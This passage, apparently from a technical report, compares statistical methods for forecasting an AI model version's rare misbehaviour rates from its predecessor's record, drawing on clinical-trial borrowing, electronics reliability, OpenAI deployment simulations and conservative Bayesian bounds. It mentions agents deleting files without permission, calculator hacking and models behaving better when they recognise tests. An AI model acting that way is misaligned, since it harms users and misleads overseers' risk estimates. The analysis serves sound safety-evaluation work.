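### How the methods compare in simulation

Van Rosmalen and colleagues compared the methods on simulated survival data modelled on the leukaemia trials. Each dataset had three earlier trials, with 150 control patients each, and a current trial with 150 patients in each arm. The treatment either cut the death rate by 30% or had no effect. They simulated 500 datasets for each setting, and varied how much the trials differed from one another and whether survival improved steadily over time.

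The table gives each method's power (how often it detected a real effect) and false-positive rate (how often it found an effect that was not there). The target false-positive rate was 5%, and simulation error is 2 to 3 percentage points either way.

| Method | Power, small differences | False positives, no differences | False positives, large differences | False positives, steady trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
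| Current trial only | 69% | 4.6% | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Full pooling | 84% | 5.2% | 54.2% | 16.2% |
| Fixed weight of 0.5 | 84% | 3.6% | 42.8% | 11.8% |
| Normalized power prior | 82% | 3.8% | 10.2% | 8.4% |
| Commensurate, spike and slab | 83% | 4.4% | 17.2% | 13.8% |
| Test-then-pool | 72% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Partial pooling | 76% | 3.0% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Partial pooling with robust mixture | 74% | 3.4% | 4.8% | 4.0% |

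The methods that borrowed most when the trials were alike also made the most errors when the trials differed. Van Rosmalen and colleagues prefer partial pooling, with or without the robust component, and generally advise against fixed weights. They think the normalized power prior borrowed too much because its uniform prior gives little probability to weights near zero. Partial pooling would allow a modest reduction in trial size, about 14% when differences between trials are small and 10% when they are moderate.

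All the methods gave roughly unbiased estimates when there was no trend. When the death rate fell by 5% from each trial to the next, every borrowing method except test-then-pool gave a biased estimate, and none of those methods borrowed less as a result. Including the order of the trials in the model removed most of the bias but also most of the benefit of borrowing, as the power of partial pooling fell to 71%, against 69% for the current trial alone. Trends matter for AI models because developers usually try to reduce misbehaviour from one version to the next.

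The methods would probably perform worse on AI models than these results suggest. The leukaemia trials each recorded between 181 and 474 deaths, whereas the successor model in the file-deletion example has one event. The largest differences between trials in the simulation correspond to a τ of about 0.57, less than the 0.7 estimated from the GPT-5 series. The simulation also did not include a new trial that differed from the earlier ones by more than they differed from each other. Van Rosmalen and colleagues note that the robust component is meant for this situation. A behaviour introduced by retraining would be an example.

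### What the FDA asks for when trials borrow data

The FDA released its non-binding draft for comment on 12 January 2026, but regulators have already accepted borrowed data in some cases. In 2022 the FDA approved Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infection, supported by an analysis that added an earlier trial's data to the final trial's.

The FDA asks a company that borrows data to justify doing so, considering whether it could run a trial without borrowing and how relevant the old data are. The company should fix the prior in advance. It should review all the relevant evidence, including unfavourable evidence, and describe the sources it left out as well as those it used. It should also report how many patients' worth of information the prior contributes, show by simulation what happens when old and new data conflict, and repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors. The FDA notes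 that dynamic methods often perform better than fixed discounts under such conflict, but have more settings that the company must justify.

An AI assessor could easily meet many of these demands. The assessor can fix the mixture weight and the vague prior before testing, publish the code, simulate a tripled rate and repeat the analysis with different starting weights. With one deletion in 50,000 tasks, starting weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 give bounds of 3.0, 3.7 and 4.4 per 100,000. All three are below the 7.8 from ignoring the predecessor, partly because even the vague prior counts as one event in 50,000 tasks. A reviewer would need to see both the mixture bound and the bound that ignores the predecessor.

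The FDA also prefers individual patient records to summaries, and suggests reanalysing old data with the method planned for the new trial when the original analysis used a different one. For an AI model, this would mean keeping the predecessor's task logs and grading them again with the successor's grader. A developer could regrade the logs if it still had them, but an outside assessor would depend on the developer to get them.

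The draft's advice against using the false-positive rate to measure how much a prior borrows is less useful for AI models. The FDA gives this advice partly because the calculation assumes no effect when the prior assumes there is one. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, describes a wider dispute over whether Bayesian trials should have to meet false-positive targets at all, and cites the statistician Frank Harrell's view that combining Bayesian methods with such targets causes confusion. An assessor who mainly fears approving a model that has become worse still needs to know how often the method would do so. The simulations of conflict that the FDA demands cover this, and would reveal results like the 65% failure rate after a tripling.

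Relevance is the hardest requirement to meet. Lesaffre and colleagues list Pocock's conditions for using old control patients, and the first is that the old patients received exactly the same treatment as the new ones. A new model version fails this condition by definition, because the model has changed. Lesaffre and colleagues consider Pocock's conditions too strict for practice and describe a later proposal to identify and quantify the differences instead. For AI versions, that again requires an estimate of how much behaviour changes. Van Rosmalen and colleagues excluded two of the four earlier leukaemia trials as too old before applying any of the methods.

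An AI developer may also find it harder than a drug company to argue that it has no alternative to borrowing. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, reports that the industry group BIO has objected to the draft's emphasis on borrowing where trials are hard to run. Children with a rare disease are hard to recruit, but a developer can often run another 200,000 test tasks. For a behaviour that occurs twice in 100,000 tasks, the FDA's question about alternatives would often lead to a longer test. The case for borrowing is stronger for behaviours that are far rarer or that appear only in real use.

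## Running the old and new versions on the same tasks

A developer that still has the old version can measure the change between versions by running both on the same tasks and comparing how often each misbehaves. This replaces an assumption about the change with data, but the data also contain errors.

### Ratio scaling

Ratio scaling multiplies the predecessor's rate in real use by the ratio of the two versions' test rates:

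successor's field rate = predecessor's field rate × (successor's test rate ÷ predecessor's test rate)

The test does not have to resemble ordinary use. Suppose the developer of the file-deleting agent writes 20,000 tasks that tempt an agent to delete files. The predecessor deletes files 40 times and the successor 20 times. The predecessor's test rate is 100 times its field rate of 2 per 100,000, but the forecast uses only the ratio between the two versions. That ratio is one half, so the successor's forecast field rate is 1 per 100,000. Missed deletions also cancel out, as in the GPT-5 ratios, if the grader misses the same share for both versions. The ratio is a measured value for k, the multiplier an assessor would otherwise have to guess.

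The uncertainty comes from the three counts and from the step between test and field. If x0 is the predecessor's field events, and y0 and y1 are the old and new versions' test events, then:

variance of the log forecast ≈ 1/x0 + 1/y0 + 1/y1 + δ²

The last term is the transfer error, where δ is the standard deviation of the difference between the log change in the test and the log change in the field. Carrying the old rate forward, with an allowance for change, has a variance of 1/x0 + τ², so ratio scaling is better only if 1/y0 + 1/y1 + δ² is smaller than τ², which is about 0.5 in the GPT-5 data.

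Ratio scaling is useful mainly when the test produces far more events than ordinary use does, so a test made of ordinary tasks rarely helps. If each version ran 50,000 ordinary tasks, each would delete files about once. The variance of the log ratio would be about 2, so a typical error would be a factor of 4, compared with a factor of 2 for assuming no change. Reducing the error to a factor of 2 would take about four deletions from each version, or 200,000 tasks each, even if the test transferred perfectly to ordinary use. By then the new version's own four deletions would count for more than the old version's entire record.

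Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the noise in the comparison if they tend to fail on the same ones. The variance falls by 2c/(y0·y1), where y0 and y1 are the two versions' failure counts and c is the number of shared failures beyond what chance would produce. With 20 failures each and c = 10, the variance halves from 0.10 to 0.05.

### The predecessor method in electronics

Electronics engineers have a standard form of ratio scaling in 217Plus, a failure-rate prediction method released in 2006 with US Defense Department funding. PTC's *Predecessor Analysis Overview* gives the formula as the predecessor's field failure rate times the ratio of the new product's predicted rate to the predecessor's predicted rate. The justification is that a new product is more likely to be "evolutionary than revolutionary".

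The predictions come from component models in a handbook, not from tests. They can be badly wrong, as with the circuit that failed in the field at 11 times the handbook rate. But if the handbook is wrong by the same factor for both products, the ratio of its two predictions is still right. If the predecessor fails 20 times per million hours, and the handbook predicts 4 for it and 6 for its replacement, the forecast for the replacement is 20 × 6/4 = 30 failures per million hours.

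Cancellation fails when the new product is outside the range the models were built for. Peter, Das and Pecht (2015), in *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, describe engineers extrapolating an older military handbook's model for 4K memory chips to 64K chips. The model predicted an average of 13 seconds between failures. Dividing that by a sensible prediction for the 4K chip would have given an equally absurd ratio.

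217Plus then adjusts the forecast using the new product's own test and field results. According to PTC's *Bayesian Analysis*, large data sets get more weight than small ones, and periods without failures count too. ReliaSoft's *217Plus Calculations* says an engineer can apply these adjustments at only one level of a system, so that no component is corrected twice. The equivalent error with AI models would be to use the successor's 50,000 tasks to measure the ratio and then count them again as its own record.

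The PTC formula has no term for error in the ratio, so a ratio based on weak predictions looks as precise as one based on strong ones.

### Simulating a deployment

The closest counterpart for AI models is deployment simulation, the method that Williams and colleagues tested at OpenAI. Instead of writing test tasks, they replay real conversations:

- They take a random sample of the old version's recent conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and delete everything that followed.
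- The new version writes the next reply.
- An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that no earlier version showed.
- The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix the grading instructions for each category and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
- After release, the same graders score real conversations with the new version, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

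Each simulation covers a single reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. The last step, checking predictions against outcomes, is rarely possible in safety testing.

Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a log scale. Much of that correlation would exist without any simulation, because fabricated facts are always far more common than extremist content. The median error, which OpenAI puts at a factor of 1.5, is more informative. OpenAI says the largest errors can be roughly ten times as big.

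### The test on GPT-5.4

A simulation has to predict the new model's rates better than the old rates do. For GPT-5.4, it did so in 11 of 20 categories. These included 8 of the 11 categories whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Simulation is therefore most useful when the model's behaviour has changed a lot, but the developer does not know in advance whether it has.

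Simulation was no better on average. The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the number of events that later occurred, then tested whether simulation had the better average score. The p-value was 0.66, so if the two forecasts were equally good, a result at least this favourable to simulation would occur about two-thirds of the time.

This kind of score depends mostly on common behaviours, and three categories largely determined the result. Simulation did much better than the old rate on misstated tool results, forecasting 198 per 100,000 replies when the real figure was 207 and the old rate was 65. It lost slightly more than that gain on fabricated facts, forecasting 127 when the real figure was 322 and the old rate was 268. Calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit. Without fabricated facts, simulation would have scored better than the old rates.

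On a log scale, an error by a given factor counts the same for rare and common behaviours, and which method has the smaller error depends on whether calculator hacking is included. Calculated from the published rates, the typical error across all 20 categories is a factor of 2.4 for simulation and 2.1 for the old rate. Without calculator hacking, the error for simulation falls to 1.7, while the error for the old rate is still 2.1.

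Williams and colleagues also compared simulation with a forecast based on OpenAI's difficult prompts. For each category, they fitted a line relating the logarithm of the test failure rate to the logarithm of the real rate in three earlier versions. This is a looser form of ratio scaling, which assumes that the line's slope is 1. The approach can fail, as it did for non-violent wrongdoing. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the test prompts in that category, so the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4.

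### Forecasts fixed in advance, and later corrections

The researchers publicly registered their forecasts before looking at the GPT-5.4 results, but they made the forecasts in the main analysis after the model's release. They filed the first set on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation and filed a second set on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use. They say nobody on the team saw the outcomes until 21 April.

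After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes. One had weakened the forecast based on difficult prompts. The other was the data-entry error in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts. At the mistaken 74 per 100,000, the old rate looked like a worse forecast of the real 322 than the simulation's 127, when it was much better. In an earlier version of the paper, Williams and colleagues list the results at each stage:

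| Forecasts | Better than old rate | p | Better than difficult prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Simulation's advantage over difficult prompts shrank once the errors were gone, and the researchers caution against treating the final 0.047 as confirmatory. Simulation showed no significant advantage over the old rate at any stage.

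An improved simulation also did not make every forecast more accurate. In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000. The revised forecast was 36.5 per 100,000, which was further from the actual rate of 63.4.

### Where the errors came from

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11, so the simulation predicted a steep fall, but the rate roughly tripled. An assessor who relied on the forecast would have lowered their risk estimate when they should have raised it.

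Williams and colleagues separated two sources of error by running GPT-5.4 on its own conversations as well as GPT-5.2's:

- Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate on its own conversations with its real rate isolates the test environment, since only the environment differs.
- Comparing its simulated rates on the two sets of conversations isolates the change in what users ask.

The test environment caused most of the largest errors, apparently including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT, a problem they say they have since fixed. They see the environment's role as good news because engineers can improve a test environment more easily than they can predict users.

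Errors in the environment should affect both versions, so taking the ratio of their simulated rates should cancel some of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) forecasts changes this way, simulating both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 "to remove the role of confounders". It predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce disallowed content at about the same average rate as GPT-5.5, with sexual content up by about 40% and harmful mental-health replies down by about 40%. Simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations gave rates within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones in the median category. But OpenAI had changed its simulation so much since the previous card that it could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts, so there is still no published test of the newer method.

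The older data allow a rough test. For nine categories of disallowed content, Williams and colleagues list simulated rates for the old and new versions at each of the three steps from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The table shows the typical log error of four forecasts, calculated from those rounded figures. It excludes extremism because the counts are tiny. A log error of 0.4 means a forecast is off by a factor of about 1.5, and 0.8 means it is off by a factor of about 2.2.

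| Step | Old rate unchanged | Simulated rate alone | Old rate × simulated ratio | Old rate × difficult-prompt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 | – |
| All three | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.56 | – |

(The last column has no figure for GPT-5.4 because of the zero for non-violent wrongdoing.)

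Ratio scaling from simulations was the best method for GPT-5.4 and close to the best for GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.2, its error was twice that of assuming no change. Much of that error came from two categories in which the simulated rate fell sharply while the real rate hardly moved or rose. For self-harm, the simulated rate fell from 7.3 to 1.3 per 100,000, so a simulation of 100,000 replies would contain about one event. Scaling by the ratio of failure rates on difficult prompts predicted no better than the old rate at the first version change and far worse at the second, and its transfer error alone was larger than the change it was supposed to measure.

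The simulated ratio also tended to underestimate large changes. Counting extremism, eight real rates at least doubled or halved over the three steps, and the simulated change was smaller in all eight. The real rate for hate rose by a factor of 3.3 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, but the simulated rate rose by a factor of only 1.7. For an assessor worried about a sudden deterioration, a simulated rise is probably an underestimate.

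### What these tests miss

Simulation cannot measure events too rare to appear in its sample. File deletion, at 1 in 50,000 tasks, is above OpenAI's limit of 1 in 200,000 messages, but many severe harms would fall below it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from situations where misbehaviour is likely and then correcting for the imbalance. Suppose all of the predecessor's deletions came from the 2% of tasks that involve cleaning up folders. In those tasks it deletes files 100 times per 100,000, so running 50,000 of them would yield about 50 deletions, compared with one in 50,000 ordinary tasks. Multiplying the successor's deletion rate in cleanup tasks by 0.02 gives its overall rate, provided it doesn't start deleting files in other kinds of task.

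Agents that change things outside the conversation are harder to replay. Running an unreleased model on real files risks the harm that the test is meant to predict, and a fake file system may not behave like a real one. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents before release. It reports that the tests caught failed tool calls, but any tool that would change something returns an invented response, so the effects of the agent's actions on real systems remain untested.

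Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using a second language model to imitate the tools. They gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They also showed a judge model pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them. A rate of 50% would mean it couldn't tell the difference.

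OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares two versions directly in this way. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 continued the same coding sessions, and a monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 was slightly worse in several categories, but nearly all of the misbehaviour was of low severity. Both versions reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases and neither reached level 4. However, GPT-5.4 or a pre-final version of GPT-5.5 had done the earlier part of each session, and the finished GPT-5.5 took over only for the final turn. This kind of replay will not show whether the finished version tends to go wrong early in a long task. It also works less well when the new version acts very differently from the original.

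Users will also bring new work to a more capable model, while the old version's conversations contain only the tasks that people thought worth giving it. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show robustness to a sudden jump in capabilities. If customers start letting the file-deleting agent manage their backups because it has become more reliable, replaying earlier tasks will not measure how often it deletes a backup.

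Ratio scaling can underestimate the successor's field rate if the successor recognises tests more often than its predecessor and behaves better when it does, because the test ratio falls while the field rate stays the same. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Replayed conversations seem to reduce the problem. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of conventional tests. The tempting file-deletion tasks that produce the events ratio scaling needs are likely to look like conventional tests.

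Outside assessors also lack the developer's conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated the method with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. For the deceptive behaviours, the error was a factor of 2.5 when the grader could read the model's reasoning and 3.1 when it could not, but the difference was not statistically significant. With WildChat, the method still identified the better of two models 64% of the time, so an outsider can learn something about the direction of a change but much less about its size.

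### Narrowing the between-version spread

A measured change does not have to replace the assumption that rates drift by a factor of 2 or so. An assessor can combine them in the same way as any two uncertain estimates, by weighting each according to its precision. If v is the variance of the measured log change, including the transfer error, then:

- weight on the measured change = τ²/(τ² + v)
- remaining variance = τ²·v/(τ² + v)

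The measurement effectively replaces the spread when v is much smaller than τ². When v is much larger, the assessor discounts the old version's evidence almost as much as without the measurement.

For the file-deleting agent, if τ² = 0.5 and v = 0.32 (the square of the 0.56 typical error for ratios of simulated rates), the measured change gets a weight of 0.61 and the remaining spread falls from 0.7 to 0.44. The predecessor's record can then be worth at most about 5 events, up from 2. The table shows how the estimate changes if the developer runs a paired test separately from the successor's 50,000 tasks.

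| Test result | Multiplier for old rate | Mean per 100,000 | Upper bound per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No paired test | 1 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Successor's test rate is half | 0.66 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Same test rate | 1 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Successor's test rate is double | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.4 |

A good result in the paired test lowers the bound by 2 per 100,000, and a bad one raises it above what the assessor would have reported without the test. A fixed discount could not have adjusted the estimate in response to the test result.

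The GPT-5 data suggest that the formula underestimates the forecast error. Over the 24 changes in disallowed content, the simulated ratio and the unchanged old rate had almost the same typical error, so each should get about half the weight. Moving the old rate by half of the simulated log change reduces the error to 0.49, which is better than either forecast alone but worse than the 0.39 the formula predicts. The formula assumes that measurement errors are unrelated to the size of the true change, but the simulations consistently understated the largest changes. An assessor could allow for this by using a somewhat wider spread than the formula gives.

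In the clean variant, the paired test may not give a usable ratio. If neither version deletes files, the assessor learns only that any change was too small for the test to detect. If the successor deletes files ten times and the predecessor never does, the ratio is infinite. The predecessor's million clean tasks then come from an agent that did not yet behave this way, so the assessor should use the successor's own bound of 3.8 per 100,000 or higher.

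## Worst-case bounds from confidence that the new version is no worse

An assessor who can't measure how much a model has changed may still have grounds to believe that the new version is no worse than the old one. Regulators already rely on such beliefs. French railway law requires a change to leave safety "at least equivalent" to what it was, and the FDA clears many medical devices on evidence that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, observe that nobody seemed to have worked out the mathematical implications of such a belief, and they work them out for software.

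### The worst prior that fits the assessor's beliefs

Their method is conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend, such as 90% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 tasks. Infinitely many prior distributions are consistent with such a belief. The method finds the one that gives the worst result after updating on the test data, and the assessor reports that result.

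Suppose the assessor has confidence 1 − α that the failure probability is at most y. The worst prior then has only two points. It puts probability 1 − α on exactly y, the highest value the belief allows, and α on a single higher value, z. After n tasks without a failure, the expected failure probability is at most:

[y(1 − y)^n · (1 − α) + z(1 − z)^n · α] ÷ [(1 − y)^n · (1 − α) + (1 − z)^n · α]

The formula weights each point by its prior probability and by the chance of seeing no failures in n tasks at that failure probability. The method sets z to the value that makes the result largest, so the assessor doesn't choose it. A z close to y would add little to the expected failure probability, and a very high z would almost certainly have produced a failure in the tests.

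### Replacing a system with a known failure rate

Littlewood and colleagues apply this to an old system and its replacement. The assessor knows that the old system's failure probability is p, and has confidence c that the new system's is no higher. In the worst case, the new system has a probability c of being exactly as bad as the old one and a probability 1 − c of failing every time:

expected failure probability ≤ c·p + (1 − c)·1 = 1 − (1 − p)·c

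If we treat the predecessor's record of 20 file deletions in 1,000,000 tasks as exact, p is 2 in 100,000. With c = 0.9, the bound is 1 − 0.99998 × 0.9, or about 0.1. Before any testing, an assessor who is 90% sure that the successor is no worse can claim only that its probability of deleting files on a given task is at most about one in ten.

Now suppose that the successor runs 50,000 tasks without a deletion. The worst value for z falls from 1 to about 4.1 per 100,000, and the calculation becomes:

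- A successor with a rate of 2 per 100,000 would get through 50,000 tasks cleanly 36.8% of the time, and one with a rate of 4.1 would do so 13.0% of the time.
- Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.368 = 0.331 and 0.1 × 0.130 = 0.013.
- The probability that the successor is worse therefore falls from 10% to 0.013/0.344, or 3.8%.
- The expected rate is 0.962 × 2 + 0.038 × 4.1, or about 2.1 per 100,000.

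### Why doubt dominates at first and then fades

Strigini (2025), a co-author of the 2020 paper, illustrates the initial problem in workshop slides. If an assessor is 90% sure that a system's failure probability is 10^−7, but it could be 10^−2 otherwise, the overall probability is about 10^−3, and the 10^−7 claim contributes almost nothing to that total.

Clean operation changes this quickly because very unreliable systems fail early. The table follows the file-deletion case with c = 0.9.

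| Clean tasks | Worst value of z, per 100,000 | Bound per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 10,002 |
| 100 | 1,030 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 106 | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| 50,000 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

When failures are rare, the equations that Littlewood and colleagues give simplify to:

bound ≈ p + w/n, where w·e^w = (1 − c)/(c·e)

The possibility that the new version is worse adds w/n to the worst-case bound, where n is the number of clean tasks and w depends only on c, the confidence that the new version is no worse. For c = 0.9, w is 0.039, and for c = 0.5 it is 0.28.

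The bound never falls below p. After a million clean tasks it is still 2.0 per 100,000, although the successor's own record suggests a far lower rate. This is because the assessor has said only that the successor is probably no worse, so it could be exactly as bad. Littlewood and colleagues call this caution "unhelpfully bullish" and suggest that the assessor say more about how good the old system might be. In one of their examples, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. With 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 1 in 1,000. If the assessor also gives the old system a 50% chance of never failing at all, the same tests lower the bound to 1 in 27,000.

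That remedy isn't available for an agent that has already deleted files 20 times. In the variant where the older model's record is clean, the assessor would have to defend a probability that the model could never delete files without permission. Engineers usually make such claims about much simpler software, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor.

Strigini suggests a different addition, which he calls a backup claim. The assessor may have evidence that the successor, even if it is worse, deletes files in no more than 100 of every 100,000 tasks, perhaps because it asks for confirmation before most deletions. This claim lowers the bound before testing from 10,002 to about 12 per 100,000. It stops mattering after roughly 1,000 clean tasks, because the tests alone then make higher rates implausible.

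The method can include uncertainty about the predecessor's rate. The record of 20 deletions in a million tasks supports 95% confidence that this rate is below 2.85 per 100,000. In the worst case, the 5% doubt about the old version's rate and the 10% doubt that the new version is no worse do not overlap, leaving 85% confidence that the successor's rate is below 2.85 per 100,000. The bound is then 0.15 before testing and 3.0 per 100,000 after 50,000 clean tasks. If the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse is only as large as the doubt about the old version's rate, the bound is 1 before testing, and no amount of clean testing lowers it.

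For the clean variant, the same steps start from 95% confidence that the predecessor's rate is below 0.19 per 100,000 and give a bound of 0.31. The remaining doubt, 1 − c, also allows for behaviours that retraining introduces, such as calculator hacking, which the between-version spread left out.

### What the clean runs must satisfy

Passing the tests reduces the doubt only if an unreliable successor would have failed them. The tasks therefore have to be independent and typical of real use, and the assessor has to notice every deletion.

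Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine what happens if the assessor doubts that tests are independent. Their model adds a parameter for the probability that one failure immediately follows another. When that probability is close to 1, failures come in long runs separated by long stretches without failures. A system that fails more than once in 10,000 uses could then have a probability of up to 0.9999 of passing any number of tests.

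In their examples, the assessor gives a 5% probability to such positive correlation. As clean tests accumulate, the worst-case confidence that the system meets its target rises to a maximum and then falls towards zero, because a very long clean record starts to look more like evidence of a flawed test than of a safe system. The tests may have been too easy, or the checker may have missed failures. An AI model that behaves better when it recognises a test would produce the same kind of record. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), confidence doesn't fall this way if the assessor gives the system some chance of being free of faults, as with reactor software.

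Records that lack detail cause a similar problem. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) find that when logs count a classifier's errors without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers, even a deliberately cautious reading can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

The calculations so far also assume that the successor deleted nothing, but in the main working case it deleted files once in 50,000 tasks. A single failure makes the simple version of the method useless, because the worst prior now puts the "no worse" probability on a rate of exactly zero. The deletion rules out that rate, so only the doubt is left and the bound returns to 1. In their earlier paper, Salako and Muhammad show that after any failure the assessor has to divide the possible rates into at least three ranges and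 have evidence that the system is very reliable but not perfect.

For file deletion, this means adding a lower limit on the successor's rate. After one deletion in 50,000 tasks, with c = 0.9, the bound is 3.8 per 100,000 if the assessor is sure that the rate is at least 1 in 5 million, and 7.9 per 100,000 if the lower limit is 1 in 50 million. The bound therefore depends on a limit that testing can't establish. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) has a physical basis for the limit it uses for self-driving cars, since a tyre or engine can fail on a motorway however good the software is. There is no obvious equivalent basis for a lower limit on an AI agent's unauthorised deletions.

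### Reusing the old system's distribution

Littlewood and colleagues show that even when an assessor is certain that the new system is no worse, it is optimistic to use the probability distribution for the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one. Doing so seems cautious because it gives the new system no credit for being better.

In one of their examples, the old system's failure probability has a Beta distribution with a mean of about 1 in 1,000. For c = 1, the table compares the expected failure probability from reusing this distribution with their worst case.

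| Clean tests | Old distribution reused, per 100,000 | Worst case, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 8.3 | 13.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.9 | 2.6 |

Before testing, the worst-case estimate of the new system's failure rate is the same as the estimate from reusing the old system's distribution. Clean tests then quickly rule out the high failure rates in the reused distribution, and the estimate based on it drops. But a system that is no worse than the old one could also have a lower failure rate. If the old system was very unreliable, the new one might be better by just enough to pass the tests, and still be fairly unreliable. The worst-case prior moves the probability on high rates to this intermediate rate, which the tests take longer to rule out. For low rates, it assumes the new system is exactly as good as the old one.

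The gap is negligible for the file-deleting agent because almost all of the predecessor's distribution is already below 4.1 per 100,000, the middle value for 50,000 clean tasks. The gap becomes large when the new record is many times as informative as the old one, which is unusual for AI versions. The more serious error in reusing the predecessor's distribution for AI versions is assuming that c = 1.

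Littlewood and colleagues also compare their results with the classical number of tests needed for 99% confidence in a given failure rate. With c = 0.9, 100,000 clean tests support a claim of an expected failure probability of 11.4 per 100,000, whereas the classical calculation requires about 40,000 tests for the same figure. With c = 1, 100,000 clean tests support a claim of 2.6 per 100,000, whereas the classical calculation requires about 175,000. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of claim differ, but it suggests that confidence that the new version is no worse reduces the testing needed only when that confidence is close to certainty.

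### Two ways to state an improvement

Confidence that a new system is no worse can mean different things. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, compare two formal versions:

- **Overall claim:** the new system has, for example, a 95% chance of being no worse than the old one.
- **Range-by-range claim:** the chance is 95% whether the old system's failure rate was low, medium or high.

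The range-by-range claim is stronger. Under the overall claim, the entire 5% probability that the new version is worse could fall on cases where the old system was excellent, and a good record makes those cases likely.

Their example is a self-driving car that needs 95% confidence in fewer than 1 fatal event per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers. The developer is already 90% confident of having met a goal 100 times stricter. With no older record, the car would need to drive 75.5 million miles without a fatality. The table, calculated from their formula for the overall claim, gives the miles needed when an older version or a different city has also had no fatalities.

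| Clean miles on the old record | Clean miles needed on the new |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 81 million |
| 75.5 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 7.55 billion | 87 million |

The old record is most useful at a length of 460 million miles, where it cuts the new testing by more than three-quarters. The most useful length is 475 million miles for the range-by-range claim, and 529 million if the developer's 90% confidence in the goal covers only the old version. Of these three cases, the range-by-range claim gives the most confidence.

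A longer record then makes the worst-case bound worse, because the stated beliefs don't rule out an extremely safe old version followed by a new one just bad enough to miss its target. Each additional clean mile makes an extremely safe old version more likely, which makes this combination more likely too. Salako and colleagues expect readers to find this scenario unreasonable. They advise the assessor to look for evidence against it and add that evidence to the stated beliefs, but warn that an absurd worst case can be an extreme version of a plausible one.

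A very short record for the old version also does slight harm, raising the distance the car needs to drive from 75.5 million miles to 81 million. This happens because the worst-case prior assigns part of the probability that the new version is good to cases where the old version always fails, and the old version's first success rules those cases out.

Confidence that the new version is no worse can also be too low to affect the miles needed. If the developer is 90% confident in the safety goal and only 80% confident that the new version is no worse, changing the 80% slightly has no effect.

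An assessor could exploit these differences by choosing whichever claim needs the least testing. Salako and colleagues call this unethical and dangerous, and say that only the prior evidence should determine the form of the claim.

### Extending use in stages

The doubt is greatest when the successor has no record, so a developer can limit the harm by limiting early use. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose operating a new type of system on a small scale first, then expanding its use as it operates safely, while keeping the risk of mishaps acceptable. They use conservative Bayesian inference to bound the probability of operating for a limited future period without a failure.

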